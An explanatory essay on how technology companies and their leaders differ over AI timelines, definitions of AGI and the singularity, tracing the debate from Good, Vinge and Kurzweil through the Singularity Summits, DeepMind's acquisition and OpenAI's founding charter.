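# How technology companies differ over AI timelines and the singularity, and why

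## The singularity, AGI and timelines: what the companies disagree about

Technology companies disagree about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed human abilities, and how much the world will change when it does. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote much the same on X, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). But Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks no researcher today has any reasonable ability to create what he calls "god AI", according to TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer*.

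The singularity is a hypothesised point after which AI drives change faster than people can follow or predict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. In the industry, a timeline is a forecast of when such a milestone will arrive, ideally with a probability. None of the milestones has a settled definition, so some of the disagreement between companies is about definitions, and the rest is hard to judge until those are clear.

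### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest of these ideas is the intelligence explosion. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

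In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) built on Good's idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. Vinge argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four routes to that point: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected the singularity within thirty years, and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If it never came, he thought hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up.

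In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He attributes this to exponential growth across technology in general, with the rate of fundamental innovation doubling every decade. Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that their conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's. He expected people to merge with the machines rather than be left behind, and the distinction between the two to disappear.

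Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the arithmetic behind the later date:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. One year's new hardware then performs at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
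- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ computations per second. A year's new hardware then has about a billion times the capacity of all those brains, and Kurzweil counts this as the singularity.

The last step in Kurzweil's calculation is weak. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the break should come when machine computing capacity exceeds human capacity a billionfold, rather than when the two are equal in the early 2030s. The calculation also covers only hardware, so Kurzweil needs a separate argument, from progress in brain science, that the software will arrive in time. In a sequel, he again predicted that brains and AI would join by 2045, and he told Science Friday in an interview about that book that he was sticking with the prediction.

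### Three senses of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were treating three separate theses about the singularity as one. Kurzweil's thesis, accelerating change, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, along smooth curves. Vinge's thesis, the "event horizon", holds that we can't predict what a smarter mind would do, because we would have to be that smart ourselves. The intelligence explosion thesis, which Good and Yudkowsky favoured, holds that AI systems would design better AI systems, each step faster than the last.

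The three theses support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to describe the year 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable after smarter-than-human AI arrives, and that such AI wouldn't change the trend. Vinge's thesis rules out the first assumption, and Good's rules out the second.

The intelligence explosion is also the only one of the three that depends on a single quantity. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size. Starting from one improvement, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.8, the total approaches 5 and the process stops. If *k* is above 1, the total keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit.

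Nobody knows what *k* is, and there are good reasons to think it depends on more than intelligence. Training an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power, and Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* explains that only the algorithms come mainly from thinking. One study found that the biggest past advances in algorithms themselves needed large increases in computing power. If that remains true, a shortage of chips could hold up a million automated researchers. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* partly answers this by separating three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs and chip production. The software loop would probably start first, because training a new model takes far less time than building a factory. If that loop is too weak to produce runaway progress by itself, the loops might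 still do so in combination.

A speaker can easily accept one of these theses and reject another. At a conference in September 2026 Huang agreed that the AGI moment had arrived, as 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声*, reported for a Chinese financial news site. He also defended recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI, as a reasonable collection of engineering methods. What he rejected was the idea that the loop would spiral out of control, on the grounds that a company must test a product before releasing it. So Huang accepts the feedback loop and denies the explosion. (The reason he gave is not a strong one. Tests before release govern what leaves the company, and have little bearing on how fast the loop runs inside it.)

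Altman combines the theses differently. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he described a gradual transformation in which each new ability soon becomes routine. His account keeps accelerating change but drops the limit to prediction, since daily life continues to look normal. On this view, almost any advance can count as a sign that the singularity is here. Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it has not arrived, because AI does not yet set its own goals or sustain itself. Jackson and Altman could still agree about what existing systems can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, adds in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Altman's essay never defines the term.

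Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a third case. He expects extremely capable AI soon, but he has also written that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, takes the line as a reminder that even superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond the best people in nearly every field, would still face physical bottlenecks. For example, experiments on living cells have to wait for the cells to grow or respond.

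### The companies' milestones

Most companies prefer to talk about AGI, which sounds more like an engineering target than "the singularity" does. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is a test of performance at work, but it doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. In its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI has also used a definition based on profits.

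Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. In a 2024 paper, DeepMind's Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues graded AI by how it compares with people. A system is "Emerging" if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. They graded narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones, and rated autonomy on its own scale, from tool to independent agent.

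Amodei avoids the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It can use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, and run as millions of copies at once. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Other leaders set a lower bar, or none. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has said that he has no pithy one-sentence definition of AGI. Huang had already declared "We've achieved AGI" by March 2026. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that no one could agree on what that meant. 龙 quotes Huang explaining his own standard at the September conference: he does not need a self-driving car to make him an omelette, and if it has a tenth of the accidents of human drivers, it is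 superintelligent at driving. Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist, argue that definitions vary mainly in ways that suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. That would explain the variety, though a definition that suits a company can still describe something real.

### One AI, several verdicts

Suppose everyone agrees that a hypothetical AI proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but completes only 40% of paid freelance projects to a professional standard.

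| Milestone | What it requires | Does this AI meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's AGI | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No, if the freelance projects are a fair sample of that work |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A grade for performance across a wide range of tasks | "Emerging" as a general system, far higher in mathematics |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Beyond a Nobel winner in most relevant fields, with weeks of independent work | In mathematics, perhaps; as a whole, probably not |
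| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | No |
| Huang's narrow superintelligence | Beats people in one domain | Yes |
| Transformative AI | Changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | The two facts do not settle it |

Even the entries that look most certain can be disputed. If the 40% of projects that the AI completes account for 60% of the money, someone could argue that it already does most of the *economically valuable* work. But it is far from doing most of it if nursing and plumbing count as work. Skilled freelancers also fail some clients, so a 40% success rate does not by itself show that the AI is worse than the median professional. An AI this good at mathematics might also be good enough at AI research to start Good's feedback loop while still failing at ordinary office jobs.

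Forecast dates also depend on what counts as AGI. Suppose two forecasters agree that the success rate will rise from 40% by 15 percentage points a year. The one who will declare AGI when the rate passes 50% expects it in eight months, while the one who requires 90% expects it in three years and four months. An economist who waits for AI to show up in productivity statistics will give an even later date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, in which a capability first exists, then companies deploy it, and then society changes measurably. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may well spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

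Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the corresponding year was 2116, 69 years later, although the respondents came from the same field and had the same evidence.

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. These people disagree about factual questions, such as whether present methods will keep improving or how quickly AI can take over AI research.

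### What counts as a company's attitude

A company does not hold beliefs the way a person does, so outsiders have to infer its attitude from its leaders' statements, its official documents, its staff's opinions and its conduct, and these often conflict.

Leaders' statements are the easiest to find and the least constrained. Marcus thinks that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. Huang suspects AI leaders who warn of catastrophe of having "ulterior reasons", as Hong reported in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026), but he sells chips, so one could suspect the same of him when he tells the public not to worry. Statements also change with the occasion. In August 2026 Huang said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026) in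 *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Both remarks can be sincere, because one is conditional advice and the other a forecast, but someone who heard only the first would have described Nvidia's attitude differently from someone who heard only the second. Investors seem to discount this kind of talk. Roytburg (2026) set out to explain why the market did not care in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

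More people review charters, safety policies, contracts and financial filings, and some of these documents create legal obligations, so a company has more to lose by exaggerating in them. They are better evidence of what a company takes seriously than of when it expects something to happen. For instance, Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions if AI becomes able to carry out AI research independently. The company evidently regards that as a real possibility, but the requirement doesn't show when it expects this to happen. Documents can also become outdated, since a founding charter can remain in place after the people who wrote it have changed their views.

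Staff may know things the public does not, and may disagree with their chief executive or one another. Their opinions are hard to sample, because employees who speak publicly are not a random selection. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to join a company trying to build it, and many employees own shares in the company they work for.

A company's conduct is the most expensive evidence of its beliefs to fake. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as an informed bet by people with something to lose. But the same investment can follow from very different beliefs. A company that expects AGI within two years will build data centres, and so will one that only expects more customers for its existing chatbot. Companies with the same forecast can also act differently, because their decisions depend on their values, finances and tolerance for risk as well. Of two companies that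 both expect AGI by 2030, one might race to build it first while the other holds back its next model.

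## 1993–2013: how the singularity idea reached Google and met resistance elsewhere

When Vinge presented his paper in 1993, the singularity was mainly a subject for novelists, futurists and a few robotics researchers. Twenty years later, its best-known advocate was a director of engineering at Google. No AI system built in those two decades came close to matching the full range of human abilities, so the idea gained supporters in the industry for other reasons.

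### Bill Joy's alarm

In 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference. Kurzweil was already predicting that people would merge with their machines. Joy had thought of such talk as science fiction, but this time he took it seriously because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) explained why the prospect frightened him.

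Joy based his dates on hardware. Until 1999 he had expected physical limits to slow progress in chips around 2010. Then a physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as transistors, had become practical. Joy concluded that computing power could keep growing at the same pace for another thirty years. If it doubled every eighteen months, it would double twenty times in that period and grow about a millionfold. Joy estimated that the machines of 2030 would be that much more powerful than the personal computers of 2000, and he thought this enough to make an intelligent robot possible.

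Joy worried most about self-replication. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might all copy themselves, and a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials. Companies were developing these technologies under competitive pressure and in pursuit of large profits. Joy concluded that people should give up research into the most dangerous ones.

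Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and it was so fragile that thinking machines had always seemed very far off to him. But he took this fragility as a reason to expect the future to go badly, rather than to doubt that it would arrive. His friend Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, was calmer. Hillis told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Altman argued roughly the same thing in *The Gentle Singularity* 25 years later.

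Joy was an insider who had co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology, as Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, pointed out. But Sun kept making workstations and servers.

### The Singularity Summits and Peter Thiel

Joy's essay publicized the idea. In May 2006, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, helped organize the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

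Accounts differ on who started the Singularity Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the founders as the institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook. But Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* reports a message from Tyler Emerson, one of the organisers, saying that a Stanford programme had organised the event and the institute had only co-sponsored it. Emerson added that Thiel had joined partly because he admired Yudkowsky's work.

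The announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, went out on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of futurists who hoped that technology would remove human limits. It listed the novelist Cory Doctorow, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, Thiel, and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and later worked on Google's driverless car.

The sums were small. The institute and sponsors paid the full $110,000 cost of the Stanford event, according to *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a discussion on the website LessWrong. The 2007 summit raised only $50,000 from tickets, and in 2008 donors including Thiel added two dollars for every dollar people paid to register. By 2009 more than 800 people were attending, at $498 for a weekend ticket. Forbes (2009) put Thiel's gifts to the institute at more than $100,000, a large sum for an organisation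 of that size, though not for him.

According to The New Atlantis, Thiel said at the 2009 summit that he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". A year later he told The New York Times that the singularity might not happen, but that there was "no good future in which it doesn't happen" (Vance, *Merely Human?*). This view about what the world needs would justify funding the work even for someone who thought success unlikely.

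Peter Norvig of Google also spoke in 2007, as did Justin Rattner of Intel and Dharmendra Modha of IBM in 2008. But the organisers invited critics too, among them the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus, so a company's presence on the programme is weak evidence of what it believed.

### Singularity University

The next step brought in corporate money. In September 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, founded Singularity University with several others. It was a school for entrepreneurs and executives, and NASA (2009) leased it space at the Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. (NASA at first counted the centre's director among the founders, then explained that he had only hosted their conference and given advice.)

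In the HuffPost article *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis named Google and the investment firm ePlanet Ventures as the university's corporate founders. A later list from the Center for Public Integrity adds Cisco, Genentech, Nokia and Autodesk. Gelles (2009) wrote in the Financial Times that the support of Google and NASA demonstrated "the growing mainstream acceptance" of Kurzweil's views.

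Companies such as Google and Nokia could sponsor Singularity University without holding any view on whether the singularity would arrive in 2045. According to Vance, Google had given the school a little over $250,000 by 2010, but had offered $30 million for an X Prize to land a robot on the Moon. The curriculum covered energy, law and finance as well as AI. Executives paid $15,000 for a nine-day course, and most of those Vance met in the spring of 2010 cared less about living forever than about their next business venture.

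The involvement of Google's own people is better evidence. Co-founder Larry Page helped set up the school, and some of the company's earliest employees gave $100,000 each of their own money. Page also spoke there in 2010, according to TIME. His co-founder, Sergey Brin, appeared at one of the courses through a remote-controlled robot with his face on its screen.

This support from wealthy people drew scorn. The journalist Andrew Orlowski told Vance that the singularity was "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship". The science writer John Horgan argued in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that the believers' success proved nothing, since he also knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

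### Doubts at Microsoft and Intel

Many AI researchers were also unconvinced. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their field. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. The location recalled a 1975 meeting there, at which biologists debated the safety of recombinant DNA.

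Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over AI. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Some panellists still wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely. The panel agreed that better methods for checking how complex systems behave would be valuable.

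The interim report contains no probabilities or dates, and hardly any argument for the panel's doubts. Its nearest thing to an argument is the remark that the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing. The remark is a useful record of what prominent researchers thought in 2009, but someone who believed in accelerating change would have expected progress to look slow at that stage. The panel also had some links to the other camp. The members named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Thrun, who had spoken at the first Summit, and Andrew Ng, who helped to start Google's deep-learning project in 2011.

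Intel's leaders disagreed about the singularity. Co-founder Gordon Moore had first described the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, now known as Moore's law, which was the starting point for Kurzweil's charts. Yet he told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that he was a sceptic and did not expect a singularity, at least for a long time. That summer Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, told the company's developer conference that the gap between human and machine intelligence could largely close by 2050. A chipmaker benefits when customers expect decades of exponential progress, but this does not explain the disagreement because it applied to both men.

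### Allen against Kurzweil

Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Bill Gates, made the sceptics' case in much more detail. In October 2011, just before that year's Summit, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* noted. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but expected it to be "a very long time coming".

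Their argument began with software, the point on which Joy had been least confident. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs it, human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. That software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Neuroscience would need to speed up enormously to provide enough understanding by 2045, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign of that.

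Allen and Greaves also saw a general reason why it would not, which they called the complexity brake. In the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they argue that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in more complicated ways. Suppose that the effort going into brain science doubles every decade, but each new discovery also takes twice as much effort as it did a decade before. Discoveries then arrive at a constant rate, however fast computers become. Allen and Greaves added that major breakthroughs come irregularly in neuroscience, as they do in nuclear fusion and cancer research, so nobody can schedule them.

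Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and alfin2200's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces his main points. Allen and Greaves had said that his law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe the regular behavior of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that the overall technological trend is similarly steady, although individual research projects are unpredictable. He also argued that a trend can outlast a particular technology. Computing kept improving after engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, because the approaching limit had pushed them to look for a replacement.

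Kurzweil took Allen to claim that every neural circuit is unique, which would make a full description of the brain's design hundreds of trillions of bytes long. He replied that the design comes from the genome, which he elsewhere put at about 50 million bytes after compression. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so the genome has one byte for every two million of them. Most of the wiring must therefore come from repeated patterns or from learning, and an AI system can learn too.

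This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is unique, but a much weaker one to the complexity brake, because a short design can still be hard to work out. A few lines of computer code can produce output from which nobody could recover the code. Horgan had objected in 2010 that geneticists had read the whole genome and kept finding deeper complexity, with little medical benefit so far.

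The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Both accepted that faster hardware was not enough, and Kurzweil agreed that researchers would have to understand how types of neuron and functional modules work. They disagreed about how much understanding was necessary and whether it would grow smoothly. Kurzweil had decades of data on the price and performance of computers, and Allen and Greaves had examples of sciences that had progressed slowly, but neither side had measured the growth of scientific insight.

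AI later advanced mainly because people with no detailed theory of the brain trained neural networks on huge amounts of data. This counts against Allen and Greaves, who had thought such a theory essential. Kurzweil was somewhat closer to right, since he noted in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. But his main argument about software also relied on brain science.

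### DeepMind and Legg's forecast

By then Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had already founded DeepMind, in London in 2010, to build general AI. Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had designed video games. Legg came out of the singularity community. He had read Kurzweil around 2000, worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who regularly spoke at the Summits, and written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He and Hassabis had met at University College London.

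Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit. According to MIRI's programme, Hassabis spoke on combining neuroscience with machine learning as a new approach to AGI, and Legg on universal measures of intelligence. They used the visit to approach Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first large investors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who spoke at the next two Summits, also invested. The conference, which had a budget of at most a few hundred thousand dollars, thus helped DeepMind raise money before Google bought it in 2014.

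In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no war or disaster intervened. Unlike Kurzweil's single date of 2029, these probabilities show how unsure Legg was. His 50% date is almost the same as Kurzweil's, but the two are not independent, because Legg has said that Kurzweil's argument about the growth of computing shaped his estimate. Like Joy, Legg feared the technology, and he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered pathogens, but he responded by building it himself.

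### Google hires Kurzweil

Page had been interested in AI long before he met Kurzweil's school. In 2000 he described AI as the ultimate version of Google, a search engine that would understand everything on the web, and said that the company was nowhere near it. At a scientific conference in February 2007 he guessed that the brain's algorithms "weren't all that complicated", according to a news report relayed in *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007). He reasoned that compressed human DNA takes up less space than a modern operating system. Kurzweil used essentially the same argument against Allen four years later.

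In July 2012 Kurzweil went to see Page about his next book, *How to Create a Mind*, which Page had read in draft. According to MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning* (2013), he wanted to start a company, not find a job. The company would build a computer that could understand language and draw inferences from it. Kurzweil recalled in a Guardian interview, quoted in insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014), that Page told him, "Do it here", and promised him Google's resources and the independence he would have at his own company.

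Kurzweil started at Google on 17 December 2012 as a director of engineering, working on machine learning and language processing, according to Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012). His one-line mission was to bring natural language understanding to Google. The task was ambitious but ordinary for a search company, and it did not require Google to accept his prediction of a singularity in 2045.

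Some outsiders worried more about the singularity movement's beliefs than about Kurzweil's job at Google. In a January 2013 post on her blog mathbabe, *Singularity Institute and Google*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the futurism and transhumanism around Kurzweil as ideologies and pointed out how close Google's leaders were to the movement.

Google went further than its rivals probably because it had a founder who already thought the brain's algorithms were simple, knew Kurzweil personally and could hire whomever he liked. Its rivals had strong technical results too. IBM had the most famous AI success of the period when its Watson system won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and it sent two people to that year's Summit to talk about commercialising Watson. Microsoft's researchers, like Google's, were getting excellent results in speech recognition from deep learning, but its founders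 disagreed about Kurzweil's books, which Gates had endorsed and Allen argued against. Google's use for software that understands language in its search business doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Microsoft also ran a search engine.

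## 2014–2021: companies founded to build AGI and companies that doubted it

Kurzweil started work on language at Google in December 2012. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose founders persuaded it to accept special terms for AGI before anyone knew how to build it. OpenAI's founders later set up their organisation with a similar expectation of AGI. Facebook, Baidu and IBM also invested in AI during these years, but the people who spoke for their AI work mostly thought AGI was too remote to plan for.

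### DeepMind's terms

Google paid about $500 million for DeepMind, according to Fortune (2023). *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that the deal also required an ethics board, which DeepMind's founders had asked for. Years later, 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

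This agreement is better evidence of what DeepMind's founders believed than of what Google believed. The founders had little reason to bargain over control of AGI unless they thought it was achievable, but Google could have signed away that control even if it thought AGI was impossible, since it would have been giving up nothing. The agreement also set no date, so it is as consistent with a forecast of 2100 as with Legg's even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

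Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to tell The Guardian who sat on the board or whether it had met. DeepMind's managers later sought more independence and considered a partial spin-off and a legal structure that non-profits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended those talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. If that board has the powers that 1843 described, Google executives would control any AGI that DeepMind builds.

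### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Musk had tried to stop the sale. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of him, he told Hassabis that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. Musk and Page were close friends, but they had argued at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, AI systems might replace people entirely. Page, as the DP Tribune retells it, asked why it would matter if machines became more intelligent than humans, and Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe.

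Page and Musk both took very capable AI seriously. They disagreed about whether machine successors would be a loss, not about timelines. The physicist Max Tegmark, who watched them argue at a party in California, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours his own species over digital minds.

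Musk told a court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of that insult, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The dates make this doubtful. Isaacson places the argument in 2013, but Musk testified that it took place in 2015, and The New York Times places it at his 44th birthday celebration that year, according to International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*. Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015, but Altman had already proposed the project to him in an email on 25 May, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The friends may well have quarrelled more than once, but the quarrel is probably a better explanation of why Musk agreed to the project than of where the idea came from.

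### OpenAI's founding and its charter

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in that email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If so, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk was easily persuaded. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that he wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

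OpenAI (2015) announced itself that December as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman, Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and others. Its founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They wanted a leading institution to be ready when it did, one that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. This is an argument for starting early under uncertainty, and someone with a long timeline could accept it. (The founders also wanted AI distributed as broadly as "is possible safely", in the copy that Conn (2015) published in *OpenAI Announced*. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".)

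In its 2018 charter, OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

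OpenAI needs a timeline to keep this promise, since it has to estimate the odds that a rival will build AGI in a given period. Few companies have committed to helping a competitor win, and it would be an odd commitment for people who thought AGI was a fantasy. But the promise let OpenAI judge which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to AGI, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before proceeding. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the promise intact.

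### Facebook, Baidu and IBM

Facebook opened its AI research laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that recognise images. The laboratory published its work openly, and Facebook used AI to rank posts, translate text and recognise faces in photographs. Zuckerberg told Fast Company in 2015 that he wanted AI to exceed human performance at seeing, hearing and using language within five to ten years, but LeCun rejected the singularity. He told IEEE Spectrum that year that the start of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential curve, so progress that seems exponential will probably meet some physical, economic or social limit.

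In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and that they should regulate it without waiting for a disaster. Eight days later, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about this during a live broadcast. Zuckerberg answered that he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios, and called their attitude "pretty irresponsible". He said that AI would diagnose diseases and make cars safer over the next five to ten years, and that anyone arguing to slow it down was arguing against those benefits. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

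Zuckerberg's reply doesn't address Musk's claim directly, because AI can save lives on the road in one decade and become dangerous in the next. The two men were also picturing different kinds of AI. Three days before Musk spoke to the governors, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had sent him an email suggesting that AGI might be less than a decade away. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, so the email can't have caused his fears, but it may have made them more urgent.

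Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017, told a conference in March 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars and overcrowd it, but nobody had landed there yet, so he saw no productive way to work on the problem. He was more concerned about workers losing their jobs to automation.

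Ng's comparison holds only if AGI is distant and early work on its dangers would be wasted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disputed that such work would be wasted. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Companies were already spending billions on making AI more capable, whereas nobody was sending settlers to Mars.

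IBM told the White House in 2016 that the term "augmented intelligence", rather than "artificial intelligence", guided its work. In January 2017 its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented principles at Davos in which the company stated that the purpose of its AI was to enhance human expertise, and that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". IBM said this position was based on science as well as principle, but offered no evidence for it. The wording suited a company that was selling its Watson software to hospitals, where doctors would decide whether to use it.

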